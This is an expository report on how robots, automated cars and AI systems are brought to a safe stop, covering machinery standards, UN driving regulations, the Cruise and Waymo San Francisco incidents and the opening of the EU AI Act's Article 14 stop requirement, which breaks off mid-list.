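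The directive requires a manufacturer to involve an outside body only for certain products listed in its Annex IV. Even for those, the manufacturer may do the checking itself if it fully follows listed standards that cover all the relevant requirements. Industrial robots are not in the annex, but some of the components that stop them are, including devices that detect people and logic units for safety functions. An independent laboratory may therefore have examined the light curtain and the safety controller without anyone outside the companies involved having examined the complete stop. The new regulation makes an outside body compulsory for safety functions whose behaviour evolves through machine learning.

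Validation, the final check that the stop does what it should, combines calculation with physical tests. Part 1 of ISO 10218 has a mandatory annex on measuring stopping time and distance. Pilz explains that a designer who measures the response time to calculate the separation distance must use the highest of ten results. If nine stops take 0.5 seconds and one takes 0.6, the designer must use 0.6, which adds 160 millimetres to the distance. The integrator also has to consider the finished machine, because a gripper heavier than the manufacturer assumed would lengthen the stop.

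Engineers test how a robot responds to faults by creating them. They might disconnect one of the two wires from a light curtain, connect the two wires together, or hold a power switch closed to imitate welded contacts. Depending on the design, the robot should stop, still respond to the remaining channel, or be unable to restart. These tests are good at exposing wiring mistakes and diagnostic functions that nobody switched on, but they cover only the faults the engineers thought of.

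### What the failure rates leave out

The rates in ISO 13849-1 cover hardware that fails at random, one machine at a time, but not workers who defeat a safeguard because it slows them down. In the studies behind DGUV's guidance, some people kept well away from the detection zone. Others took the shortest route and accepted that they would trigger a stop, as long as they lost little production. DGUV recommends fitting the zone closely around the hazard so that workers have less reason to bypass it.

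The rates also exclude deliberate attacks, although one intruder might disable the protective stop on every robot that runs the same software. Separate cybersecurity requirements address such attacks, but level 2 of IEC 62443 concerns intruders with simple means, few resources and general skills. Level 4, the highest, concerns attackers with extensive resources and specialist knowledge, which describes a hostile state much more closely.

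Software errors do not fit the calculation either, because software does not wear out. The same mistake is present in every copy from the first day and causes harm whenever the conditions that trigger it occur. For ordinary programs, ISO 13849-1 sets rules for how engineers specify, write, review and test the code, and does not assign it a failure rate.

Those rules work less well for learned software, because much of its behaviour comes from training on examples and there may be no line of code for a reviewer to correct. A camera system trained to recognise people might miss a worker kneeling behind a pallet. The robot would keep moving, but the calculated failure rate would still be 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour because every component would be working.

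Testing alone could supply the missing number, but only slowly. To show with 95 per cent confidence that dangerous errors occur less than once in a million hours, the upper limit for level d, a manufacturer would need about three million hours of testing without a dangerous error. A hundred robots running day and night would take almost three and a half years, and retraining the system could invalidate the result. The drafts of ISO 10218 that KANBrief described did not cover self-developing AI in safety functions, so a manufacturer that used such AI would have had to find another way to show that the robot stops.

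## The minimal risk condition in automated driving

A factory robot stays in one place, but a car may have to stop in a tunnel, on a bend or in the middle lane of a motorway, possibly with a broken sensor. Cutting the power at 130 kilometres per hour only leaves it coasting. Designers therefore have to treat the stop as a driving task in which the car chooses a place, gets there and stays there. Weapons that move through unsurveyed places pose a similar problem.

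### Who has to bring the car to a stop

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), better known as J3016. SAE, an engineering association, wrote it with ISO, and it contains definitions but no requirements. J3016 grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5. Up to Level 2, a person drives with assistance. From Level 3 upwards, an automated driving system does all the driving while it is engaged. At Levels 3 and 4, it operates only within its operational design domain, the conditions it is designed for, such as motorways in dry weather.

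Fallback is the response when normal automated driving cannot continue because something important has failed or the car is leaving its operational design domain. A person can perform the fallback by taking over the driving or stopping the car. An automated system performs it by reaching a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that, under J3016, is meant to reduce the risk of a crash. Regulators and ISO call the driving that brings the car to this stop a minimal risk manoeuvre.

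J3016 treats driving and fallback as separate abilities, since a system that can drive a whole motorway may be unable to leave it with a dead radar. Who performs the fallback is the main difference between Level 3 and Level 4:

- At Level 3, a person must be ready to take over. The system asks for help and keeps driving for at least several seconds, and the person then drives on or stops the car. Some Level 3 systems can pull over by themselves when there is a clear shoulder beside them, but they can't guarantee a stop of this kind everywhere they drive.
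- At Level 4, the system must be able to reach the minimal risk condition with nobody's help, because the passengers may be asleep or the car may be empty. Its designers may even prevent a passenger from taking over, if that would make a crash more likely.

In one of J3016's Level 4 examples, a city car responds to a fault by turning on its hazard lights, moving to the shoulder, parking and calling for assistance. In another, a car that has lost its main electrical supply uses a backup to complete the fallback. The system may limit the car's speed or steering during the fallback, and it may briefly operate outside its design domain.

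J3016 also defines a last resort, the failure mitigation strategy. This function belongs to the vehicle, so it can still work when the driving system cannot. It brings the car to a controlled stop in its path if a Level 3 user ignores the request to intervene for too long, or if a catastrophic event completely disables the driving system. J3016 does not count this stop as a minimal risk condition.

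### Minimal compared with what?

The right way to stop depends on the circumstances. In BSI's *Minimal risk condition*, an entry in the British standards body's vocabulary, a motorway car with a minor sensor fault might move to the hard shoulder and brake gently, while a slow urban shuttle with a damaged forward laser sensor might halt at once.

J3016 lets the minimal risk condition vary with the failure, the design domain and the conditions at the time. The legal scholar Bryant Walker Smith, writing for the Stanford Center for Internet and Society, argued that this variation makes the term ambiguous and proposed splitting it in two. The "attainable" condition is the best the driving system can achieve given everything that has gone wrong. The "expected" condition is what a properly working system should achieve with the same vehicle on the same road.

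If a driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, the car may be physically unable to reach the shoulder. Even a perfect driving system would have to stop in the lane, so the attainable and expected conditions are the same. Suppose instead that a collision with a deer destroys critical sensors on a car that can still move and steer. The shoulder may be clear, but the system can't detect this, so it stops in the lane. That may be the best it can do, but the expected condition was a stop on the shoulder, and in Smith's view the driving system has failed.

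Without the distinction, the definition becomes circular. Level 4 means that a system can reliably reach a minimal risk condition. If that condition is whatever the system can achieve, any system that reliably stops the car qualifies as Level 4, even one that always stops in a live lane when its driver doesn't respond, which is the textbook example of Level 3. Smith would therefore require at least that the car stop outside active lanes unless the road or the rest of the vehicle prevents it. He concedes that it can be hard to separate the driving system from the rest of the vehicle, for example when classifying a brake actuator.

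This drawback seems worth accepting, because otherwise a manufacturer could make the duty easier to meet by leaving out the backup power supply. A rule requiring a malfunctioning drone to reach "the least dangerous state available" would have the same flaw, because a maker could comply more easily by building in fewer options.

Smith's floor still doesn't guarantee that the stop is safe enough, because a minimal risk condition may be only the best of several bad options. Brettin, Salem and colleagues (2026), in *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability*, make this point about cars that a remote operator can drive. In earlier work, several of them simulated a remotely driven car that lost its connection on an urban road and braked in a straight line with another vehicle behind it. They varied the braking and the following driver's reaction time, and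 concluded that under their assumptions stopping this way could be unsafe. They also argue that a car that stops without examining its surroundings has not performed a minimal risk manoeuvre, even if it happens to stop somewhere harmless.

### A manoeuvre under UN Regulation 157

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) sets numerical requirements for the stop. It covers automated lane keeping, in which the car drives itself on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. A driver must stay in the seat, ready to take over. The original text limited these systems to 60 kilometres per hour, and the version that took effect in January 2023 allows up to 130.

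The sequence begins when the system detects that it must hand control back to the driver. The trigger may be a planned event, such as a motorway exit, or one just detected, such as roadworks, bad weather or missing lane markings. It may also be a technical failure or the driver's behaviour. The system must prompt the driver to take over if the driver unbuckles the seat belt or leaves the seat for more than a second.

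The table describes a car travelling at 130 kilometres per hour whose driver never responds. The car is assumed to hold its speed during the request, begin the manoeuvre as early as the regulation normally allows, and then brake at the normal limit.

| Time since the request | What the system does | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| 0 seconds | Shows a visual warning with a sound or vibration, and shuts off any film or other entertainment on the car's displays | 0 metres |
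| 4 seconds at the latest | Escalates the warning, which must now include vibration | 144 metres |
| 10 seconds at the earliest | Starts the manoeuvre, switches on the hazard lights and brakes at up to 4.0 m/s² | 361 metres |
| About 19 seconds | Reaches a standstill and switches itself off, with the hazard lights still on | 524 metres |

For an event known in advance, the car must make the request early enough to stop before reaching the event, even if the driver does nothing. In this example, it must ask at least 524 metres before the place where automated driving has to end. At 60 kilometres per hour, the distance is about 200 metres.

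The 4.0 m/s² limit is probably meant to protect road users behind the car. The car may brake harder very briefly, for instance to jolt the driver into paying attention, or after a severe failure. A severe failure also removes the ten-second wait. Braking above 5.0 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre, a separate function for avoiding an imminent collision, after which the system continues driving.

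Detecting an unresponsive driver can take longer than stopping the car. The system must assume the driver is unavailable unless it has detected at least two signs of availability, such as blinking or a deliberate head movement, in the last 30 seconds. It then gives a warning for up to 15 seconds before formally requesting that the driver take over. If both periods run to their limits, a car at 130 kilometres per hour whose driver has passed out will travel more than two kilometres before it stops. This delay is tolerable only because the driving system is still working properly throughout.

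The car must stop in the area that offers the greatest reduction in risk "under the given circumstances", which include system failures. This is close to Smith's attainable condition. But the regulation also sets a partial minimum, because a system may exceed 60 kilometres per hour only if it can change lanes during the manoeuvre. A faster car can therefore try to reach the shoulder. It must normally wait three seconds before starting to move across, and it uses its indicators instead of its hazard lights while moving across.

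The rules allow that lane change to disrupt other traffic slightly more than usual. An ordinary lane change should not make an approaching vehicle brake harder than 3.0 m/s², but during a minimal risk manoeuvre the limit is 3.7 m/s². If the sensors detect nothing behind in a normal traffic lane, the system must still assume that a vehicle is approaching from just beyond their range, at 30 km/h over the speed limit or at 160 km/h, whichever is lower.

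Pressing the red button on a factory machine stops the machine, but switching off an automated driving system on a motorway could leave a moving car with no driver. The regulation therefore requires protection against accidental deactivation, such as a double press, and the driver must be in control of the steering when the system switches off. During the manoeuvre, the driver can take control by braking, accelerating or steering while holding the wheel, or by taking hold of the wheel while visibly paying attention.

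Once the car has stopped, it may not move away without manual input, and the driver can't reactivate the system until the engine has been started again. Like the latch on an emergency stop, this prevents the machine from resuming on its own. Regulation 157 therefore covers acting on the stop, the end state, holding that state and restarting, which are the four steps the American weapons directive covers least.

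### Choosing between kinds of stop

Not every car will have enough working equipment to change lanes. ISO's *Intelligent transport systems* (2024), the first part of standard ISO 23793, sorts minimal risk manoeuvres into types and gives principles for deciding which type a car can perform in a given situation. It specifies control requirements and test procedures for the two simplest, type 1 (a straight stop) and type 2 (a stop within the lane). A second part, still in draft when Kröger and Brettin described it in 2026, covers stopping on the shoulder.

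How an automated car stops depends largely on which of its systems still work. Stopping in a straight line requires little more than brakes. To stay in its lane, the car also needs steering and some data on where the lane goes. To reach the shoulder, it has to detect whether there is room there and whether anything is approaching from the side or behind. A car that has lost its rear sensors might therefore have to stop in its lane, even if the shoulder is empty.

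The difference between stopping in a straight line and stopping in lane matters most on a bend. A car braking from 108 kilometres per hour at 4.0 m/s² on a curve with a radius of 1,000 metres needs about 112 metres to stop. If it holds its wheels straight, it will stop more than six metres, or nearly two lane widths, to the side of its lane's path. On a straight road, the same manoeuvre would leave it in its lane.

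A designer can prepare for this by ranking the manoeuvres and having the system continuously check which remain possible. After a failure, the car attempts the best one left. The order can change with the surroundings, since a shoulder with people standing on it may be worse than a slow traffic lane.

### The rules of June 2026

Regulation 157 covers one kind of system on one kind of road. On 24 June 2026, the UN's forum for vehicle regulations adopted the first international rules for fully driverless systems, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). These rules are meant to cover all roads from motorways to complex city streets.

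The forum adopted two instruments because it works under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 falls under a 1958 agreement, which requires authorities to approve a type of vehicle before its maker can sell it. The parallel Global Technical Regulation No. 26 falls under a 1998 agreement that includes the United States, where manufacturers certify their own vehicles.

The new rules replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition". GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS*, an entry in a database of vehicle regulations, lists a late edit that changed "minimal risk manoeuvre" to "fallback to a mitigated risk condition" in an annex of the global text. "Mitigated" is weaker than "minimal", since it implies only that the car has reduced the risk. It is more accurate for a car stranded in a live lane, but neither term specifies how much risk is acceptable.

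The larger change is in how a manufacturer shows that its system is safe. Japan's representative, who co-chaired the drafting group, explained that the rules rely less on strict tests with pass or fail criteria than on three other things, according to the session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026):

- The manufacturer must have a safety management system, meaning the procedures and responsibilities by which the company controls risk. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* reports that this system must cover the whole life of the product and undergo an audit.
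- It must write a safety case, a structured argument backed by evidence that the driving system is acceptably safe for its stated use. The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads.
- It must monitor its vehicles in service and report on how they perform. Each vehicle also records safety data for the authorities to examine.

This approach can cover a robotaxi and a motorway lorry in the same regulation, which a fixed ten-second wait could not, but it makes the stop harder for an outsider to check. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance on the performance requirements. According to that guidance, the requirements specify when a car must reach a mitigated risk condition, but not how it should get there or what the end state should be. The car should end up fully stopped with its parking brake on, possibly with hazard lights.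 The guidance gives examples with very different levels of risk, including stopping in the lane, stopping on the shoulder, leaving the motorway and driving to the nearest parking space.

The experts had not settled how much should depend on whether a person is available to take over. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026), SAE argued in April 2026 that systems must aim to stop in a safe location that complies with traffic rules, whether or not such a person is available. Another proposal that month was to drop an explanation of the differences because the group had not fully explored them. The guidance was still a draft when the forum's working party put it on the agenda for September. It cannot add obligations to the rules.

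In its comments on the draft global regulation, the carmakers' Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026) objected that nobody had an objective measure for the regulation's benchmark, a "competent and careful human driver". Consumer Reports (2026) shared this concern in its own comments, but worried more that manufacturers alone would decide whether their systems were safe enough, so it asked the American regulator to ensure independent assessment of safety cases. It also wanted incident reports to state the distance driven and whether the system had initiated a minimal risk condition, so that regulators could calculate rates.

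### What manufacturers must report

The new rules require manufacturers to report a failure to reach a mitigated risk condition when one is necessary. In its April submission on the accompanying guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), SAE pointed out that manufacturers do not have to report that a car reached the condition in an unsafe place, a term the regulation does not define, or that it had conflicts with other road users on the way there.

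A car that stopped on a level crossing, or forced a cyclist off the road while pulling over, could therefore count as a success under this heading. Other reporting duties would probably cover injuries, such as those of the pedestrian whom a Cruise robotaxi dragged while pulling over in 2023. The omission matters more for near misses and badly chosen stopping places that hurt nobody, because engineers could learn from them that a stopping strategy is dangerous before it injures someone.

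SAE described the text as it stood in April. The forum amended the fallback requirements again before the June vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs, so the final duty may differ in detail.

### When the rules take effect

Regulation 185 is not yet in force. Under the formal treaty notice dated 30 July 2026 (United Nations, 2026), the parties to the 1958 agreement have six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will enter into force at the end of that period, around 30 January 2027. News reports in the summer had given an earlier date, about a month after the vote.

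The global technical regulation has no comparable starting date for vehicles on the road. According to the *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026) from NHTSA, the American road safety regulator, each party to the 1998 agreement is expected to begin its own national process for adopting some or all of the text. A country that decides it can't do so must explain why in writing. NHTSA's own rules would have to go through the usual domestic procedure.

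China's mandatory standard GB 44721:2026 will apply to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. According to GlobalAutoRegs, it requires a Level 3 system to perform a risk-reducing manoeuvre when the user fails to take over, and to be able to change lanes to do so.

### Getting a stopped car moving again

Under Regulation 157, release is fairly simple because someone in the driver's seat can look around, restart the engine and drive off. Before the automated system can take over again, it must pass a self-check and have no fault that affects safe operation, and the vehicle must be on a suitable road in suitable conditions.

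In *Automated vehicles*, Kröger and Brettin (2026) examined what should happen after an automated car reaches a minimal risk condition and found that existing rules and standards barely address it. Their study concerns privately used cars in Europe. If a stopped car is empty, nobody aboard can check its surroundings, so a remote operator may have to decide whether it can leave.

They began by listing nearly 30 reasons for a minimal risk manoeuvre, in three groups. Some arise while the car is within its design domain, including crashes, software errors, lost radio contact, flash ice and objects on the road. Others arise when the car reaches the limits of that domain. The rest are events that the designers did not anticipate or had dismissed as too unlikely.

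What has to happen before release depends on why the car stopped. A car that stopped for a fog bank can probably leave when the fog lifts. One that has lost one of its two power supplies may still drive normally, but another failure could leave it without the power to stop safely. A car with damaged sensors may be unable to determine whether it is fit to move.

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), as Kröger and Brettin quote it, allows a fully automated vehicle to leave the minimal risk condition only after the system's self-checks, a human operator or both confirm that the cause has gone. ISO 23793-1 is stricter and always requires human interaction before the vehicle resumes driving. German rules give the operator the job of checking the manoeuvres that the vehicle proposes and suggesting another if necessary.

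None of this covers cases where the cause of the stop persists. Kröger and Brettin found no instructions for removing a defective car from the road, and nothing on whether a car with a partial failure may continue driving. The EU regulation leaves the operating procedure to the manufacturer's manual.

The operator can usually leave the car where it is, return it to traffic, or move it slowly to a better place. Suppose a fault has stopped it in a motorway lane. Staying there risks a high-speed collision from behind. But if the operator tries to move it to the shoulder, the connection may drop halfway, the fault may make the car swerve into a faster lane, or drivers who have started to steer around a stationary car may be surprised when it moves. The operator may have to make this choice after a long, monotonous period, while responsible for several other vehicles and relying mostly on the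 car's own sensors for information.

Kröger and Brettin worked through such decisions with "scenario trees", which branch at yes-or-no questions. They did this for five of the reasons, in two brainstorming sessions with at most eight participants. They attached no probabilities to the branches, so their results show what kinds of decision can arise but not how often. In most of the cases they examined, the car could stop as intended, but in some it would have kept driving in breach of traffic rules or its own design limits.

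Waiting for a person to release the car can also be dangerous. Under the draft global regulation, a car should remain stationary after a collision until a "road safety agent" directed it to move. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation objected that such a person may not be available quickly in parts of the United States. Even a car on the shoulder may become less safe as the traffic around it changes.

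Some operators will therefore have to choose between leaving the car in an unacceptable position and moving it at an unacceptable risk. Kröger and Brettin suggest preventing that choice by restricting where the car may drive. Any stretch of road where it couldn't make an acceptable stop would be outside its operational design domain, even if it could drive there well.

Brettin and colleagues apply the same idea to a lost connection. In their example, an automated car reaches roadworks that it can't handle, and a remote operator guides it through. If the link fails halfway, the operator can't stop the car, and the driving system may be unable to stop it safely because the system is outside the conditions it was designed for. They would give the car a dedicated system for making a minimal risk manoeuvre without the link, and allow remote driving only where that system could bring the car to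 an adequate stop.

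## When a safe stop caused harm: Cruise in 2023 and Waymo in 2025

In October 2023, a driverless Cruise taxi in San Francisco ran over a pedestrian and stopped. It should have stayed there, but it tried to pull over and dragged her along the road. In December 2025, during a power cut in the same city, driverless Waymo taxis stood in traffic waiting for remote staff to confirm that they could go, when they should have moved. Pulling over and waiting for confirmation were both meant to reduce risk.

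### The Cruise crash

At about 9:29 p.m. on 2 October 2023, an empty car belonging to Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, was waiting at a red light beside a human-driven Nissan. After the light turned green, both cars drove across the junction towards a crossing that a woman had entered against the pedestrian signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane, then stopped in the Nissan's lane because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The Nissan hit her and threw her in front of the Cruise car, and the Nissan's driver fled.

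The law firm Quinn Emanuel investigated how Cruise handled the crash, and the engineering consultancy Exponent analysed the car's data. Cruise (2024) filed both reports with the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses paid passenger services. The table gives Exponent's timings, counted from when the Cruise car hit the woman.

| Time | What happened |
|---|---|
| −2.9 seconds | The Nissan hits the woman at 35 km/h; the Cruise car is in the next lane at 28 km/h |
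| −0.78 seconds | She lands in the Cruise car's lane; the car is 6.5 metres from the point where it will hit her |
| −0.25 seconds | The Cruise car begins to brake and steer right |
| 0 seconds | Its front bumper hits her at 30 km/h |
| 0.23 seconds | Its left front wheel runs over her |
| 1.78 seconds | The car stops |
| 1.83 seconds | It moves off again to pull over, with the woman underneath |
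| 3.8 seconds | A wheel slips because her body is resisting the car's motion |
| 5.8 seconds | The software detects that the wheels are turning at different rates and starts to stop the car |
| 8.8 seconds | The car comes to rest after dragging her about 6 metres at up to 12 km/h |

Exponent calculated that the car could have avoided her only if it had requested braking at least 0.78 seconds before impact, which is when she landed in its lane, so it had no time to recognise her. But the safety engineer Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that the car had been tracking her when the Nissan hit her, two seconds earlier, and did not slow down. The dragging is less disputed. Even Exponent concluded that an attentive human driver would have noticed some sort of impact and investigated before driving on.

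### Why the car moved again

Cruise's software chose its response to a collision partly by where on the car the impact had occurred. It inferred this from the last known position of the object it had been tracking. Just before the impact, the car's laser sensors could detect only the woman's raised leg, which was bent towards the next lane, so the software recorded a side collision. It would have made an emergency stop after a frontal collision, but it was programmed to stop in the outermost lane after a side collision.

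The car was already in the outermost lane, but its map mislabelled the edge of that lane. The software therefore classified the car as not yet in an acceptable place to stop, and the car set off to find one. If either the map or the impact location had been right, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

Exponent found no hardware or software fault that had contributed to the crash, so a calculated failure rate would not have revealed the problem. The fallback was dangerous because the software chose it based on a wrong assessment of the situation. Unlike cutting the power to a conveyor, pulling over safely requires an accurate assessment, which is more likely to be wrong after a collision, when sensors may be blocked and someone may be under the car.

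A much simpler check ended the dragging. The car stopped because one wheel's rotation no longer matched the others. Without that check, according to Koopman, the car might have dragged the woman up to 30 metres. Its left camera showed her legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them without recognising what they were. The wheel check couldn't identify a pedestrian either, but it did not depend on the mistaken collision report.

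Cruise's remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within about five seconds of the impact. One of them saw the woman thrown onto the bonnet and heard the bumps, but the car had waited just a twentieth of a second and was already pulling over. Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote help after any collision, even if it blocks the road.

Koopman suspects that Cruise's designers were under pressure to do the opposite, because the company had recently been heavily criticised for cars that stopped in traffic. In August 2023, around ten robotaxis had stopped at the same time in North Beach, a San Francisco neighbourhood with narrow streets. They clustered in the travel lanes and could not clear the road, according to Tandon, Tapia Lopez and colleagues (2026) in *When Stopping Fails*. Koopman does not claim to have evidence of this pressure, but any designer who shortens the wait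 to keep traffic moving also shortens the time someone has to notice a mistake.

### What the recall changed

Cruise's *Equipment Recall Report* (2023), submitted to the American road safety regulator NHTSA on 2 November, covered all 950 copies of its driverless software. According to the report, the car could pull over when it should have stayed still after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in front of it. Cruise updated its collision-detection software and reported that, with the update, the car would have stayed still on 2 October.

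That evidence covers only one crash and does not show how the update would handle other collisions that the sensors misread. The official form, Cruise's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report* (2023), lists the cause of the defect as "not reported". Neither document explains how the new software distinguishes a frontal collision from a side one.

Cruise estimated that a similar collision with a risk of serious injury could happen once in every 10 million to 100 million miles of driving. Its cars had driven a little over five million. If the estimate was right, the chance of at least one such crash over that distance was only about 5 to 39 per cent, so road testing on that scale could easily have missed the problem. At the same rate, a fleet driving 100 million miles a year would average one to ten such crashes.

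NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2025), the note closing the agency's investigation, records that Cruise had stopped doing business and that none of its driving software remained on public roads. There was therefore little chance to see whether the update worked in driverless traffic.

Regulators also had trouble finding out what the fallback had done. More than 100 Cruise employees knew about the dragging before the company met officials on 3 October, according to the Quinn Emanuel report. Cruise's representatives played or tried to play a video that showed it, but poor internet connections interfered in several meetings, and the representatives did not point it out. Cruise's first written report to NHTSA also omitted the dragging. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October. Any rule that relies on manufacturers to report failed stops, as the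 new UN regulation does, must require them to describe what the vehicle did after the first impact.

### The blackout of 20 December 2025

A substation fire cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco and turned off many of its traffic lights. Waymo (2026) told the Public Utilities Commission that its robotaxis treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns. Sometimes a car also asks a remote employee to confirm that it may go, and waits for the answer. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the company introduced these checks as a precaution early in its deployment, and they had worked in smaller outages.

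Waymo reported no notable problems at dark signals for the first few hours. At about 5 p.m. the cars' requests began to arrive much faster than usual, answers took longer, and some cars waited at junctions for a reply. At about 5:55 p.m. the company suspended its service and began to park its cars or call them back.

A modest surge in requests can overwhelm a system like this. Suppose 20 remote employees each need 30 seconds per request, so together they can answer 40 a minute. At 35 requests a minute, few cars wait long. At 50, the queue grows by ten a minute, so after ten minutes 100 cars are waiting and a new request takes two and a half minutes to reach the front. These numbers are invented because Waymo has declined to disclose how many cars it has per remote employee.

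The legal scholar Smith, in *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, noticed that the stationary robotaxis also blocked each other, so staff might have had to free particular cars first. He thinks this is difficult for a system that treats each car separately. He also thinks the jams support his proposed minimum standard for a minimal risk condition, since a system that simply pauses in a live lane where a human driver would not is arguably only Level 3.

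### How many cars stalled

The county transportation authority, SFCTA, wrote that more than 1,500 Waymo robotaxis stalled. That is almost certainly the number of stops rather than cars, because Waymo reported 1,593 "stoppage events" among the 829 cars that operated in the affected area between noon and 11 p.m. A stoppage event is a stop of at least two minutes in which the car can't proceed without outside help.

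In more than 96 per cent of these stops, the car later drove on by itself. Staff had to retrieve the rest, which is consistent with the authority's figure of at least 63 manual retrievals. Waymo points out that some of the retrieved cars had parked out of the way, and that some stops had nothing to do with dark signals. But the figures don't distinguish a two-minute stop from a 40-minute one. At a city hearing in March 2026, the company declined to say how long its cars had obstructed traffic.

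Waymo also says its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. Even if every long stop had been at a dark signal, the cars would have made more than four crossings for each long stop. That rate may be tolerable for one car, but in a fleet of hundreds the stops added to the jams because they came close together in the same streets.

The city's records show what this meant for emergency crews. SFMTA's *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) list three cases in which Waymo cars interfered with the fire department:

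- At about 2:20 p.m., firefighters arriving at the burning substation had to move a car that was blocking traffic. This was well before the surge in requests.
- A stationary car stopped an ambulance sent out at 5:14 p.m. and delayed it by 40 minutes.
- Another car blocked a fire crew on its way to a working fire. A dispatcher who had phoned Waymo at 5:43 p.m. was still on hold ten minutes later.

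Dispatchers made 31 calls to Waymo's hotline for emergency services that afternoon and evening, and one employee was on the line for 53 minutes, mostly on hold. Mayor Daniel Lurie eventually phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked for the cars to be taken off the streets, according to Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025).

SFMTA identified 42 incidents involving automated vehicles between 2 p.m. and midnight, compared with six the previous Saturday. It believes the true number was higher because staff were too busy to record everything, but acknowledges that the effects of stalled cars are hard to separate from those of the blackout. Reports peaked between 6 and 8 p.m., after Waymo had suspended the service. Some reports may have reached the city late, but a fleet also needs time to clear the streets after its operator gives the order, especially when they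 are already jammed.

The blackout was a common-cause failure. The same event put out traffic signals, cut power at some of Waymo's facilities and increased the city's emergency calls by about 40 per cent. A company that had sized its remote staff on the assumption that cars would need help at unrelated times would have had far too few people. If the mobile networks had also failed, as Smith warned they might, the cars could have received no remote help.

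### Fixes and the regulators' response

Waymo now has an alert for spikes in requests about dark signals. It can also mark a region as blacked out, so that cars there have more context and send fewer confirmation requests. At the March hearing, Waymo apologised and reported more training for hotline staff and a way to prioritise urgent problems.

Marking a region should help in the next blackout because it removes some of the human checks, which Waymo did not have enough people to carry out. Waymo can make a reasonable case for removing them, since its cars have made thousands of successful crossings. The fix does little for a different emergency, such as an earthquake, in which the cars might need help with blocked roads or damaged bridges.

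Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should require proof that companies can handle an earthquake. San Francisco asked the state to make operators write emergency plans, test them in exercises with city agencies and update them as their fleets grow. It also wanted the number, duration and location of stops. According to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), Waymo had at first refused to give even the number, citing trade secrets. It released the number three weeks later.

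In CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026), the Public Utilities Commission's staff approved Waymo's expansion to more of California that August, after asking how the company would protect riders during major disruptions. Waymo had answered by describing its procedures. San Diego's public transport operator cited the blackout in objecting that stalled cars could block its tram tracks. The staff ruled this outside their review because the Department of Motor Vehicles is responsible for safe operation on public roads. That department had approved the expansion a month before the blackout. Neither approval appears to have required Waymo to show that its fleet could keep out of the way during a blackout.

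### Other fleet-wide stops

On 31 March 2026, more than 100 robotaxis run by the Chinese company Baidu stopped at about the same time in Wuhan. Some passengers were stuck for up to 90 minutes, because they couldn't open the doors or were afraid to step into heavy traffic. *Over 100 Self-Driving Robotaxis Stop Working Simultaneously* (Spooky, 2026) attributes the count to the city's traffic police. The article is weak evidence, because it appeared on Oddity Central, a website for curiosities, and gives no established cause. Still, a fault in something the cars shared is much more likely than 100 separate breakdowns in one evening.

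Waymo's later problems in San Francisco had more to do with street conditions, and better information about power cuts would not have helped. Dozens of its cars became stranded in traffic after the fireworks on 4 July 2026, and some ran out of power and needed towing (ABC7 San Francisco, *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets*, 2026). On 18 November the company paused its service during a storm after several cars got stuck on flooded streets and caused jams (Campbell, *Waymo pauses service in San Francisco after robotaxis get stuck*, 2026).

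*When Stopping Fails*, by Tandon and colleagues, describes a wider pattern of such events. It lists 11 publicly reported cases or complaints, mostly about robotaxis. In Austin, for example, cars that pulled over in severe weather partly blocked traffic, including at a ramp, and in 2026 a car obstructed an ambulance near a fatal shooting. The paper gives no rates, so it can't show how often a fallback stop causes harm or whether the problem is growing. The list is also loose, since it includes a car that drove away from police officers and a food-delivery robot that blocked a fire engine.

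Tandon and colleagues argue mainly that a stop reduces risk only if everyone else can adapt to a stationary vehicle. They would therefore have cars follow gestures and spoken instructions from police and firefighters, and take more guidance from remote staff. If the car had been able to follow gestures, the ambulance crew might have waved it aside. More guidance from remote staff would have helped little that evening, because the city's own dispatchers could not reach them.

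## Stop requirements in AI and machinery law

The stops described so far act on things that move, but many of the systems covered by the EU AI Act only produce decisions or advice, such as a ranking of job applicants or a credit score. The Act requires that people be able to stop these systems too, though its stop clause is worded more like the American weapons directive than like a machine standard.

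### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 applies to "high-risk" AI systems. A system can be high-risk because it serves a sensitive purpose listed in Annex III, such as hiring, lending or policing, or because of its role in a product, such as a medical device or a lift, covered by the EU safety laws listed in Annex I. The provider is the company that puts the system on the market, and the deployer is the organisation that uses it.

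The European Commission's *Article 14*, which reproduces the text as amended in July 2026, lists five abilities that a system's human overseers must have. They must be able to understand and monitor the system, stay alert to the temptation to over-rely on it, interpret its output correctly, and decide not to use it or to disregard, override or reverse its output. The fifth ability, in Article 14(4)(e), is to intervene in the system's operation or interrupt it with a "stop" button or similar procedure, so that it comes "to a halt in a safe state".

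Like the weapons directive, Article 14 has more detail on noticing a problem and deciding what to do than on the stop itself. It does at least name an end state, which the directive does not. But several qualifications weaken the duty:

- Overseers need these abilities only "as appropriate and proportionate".
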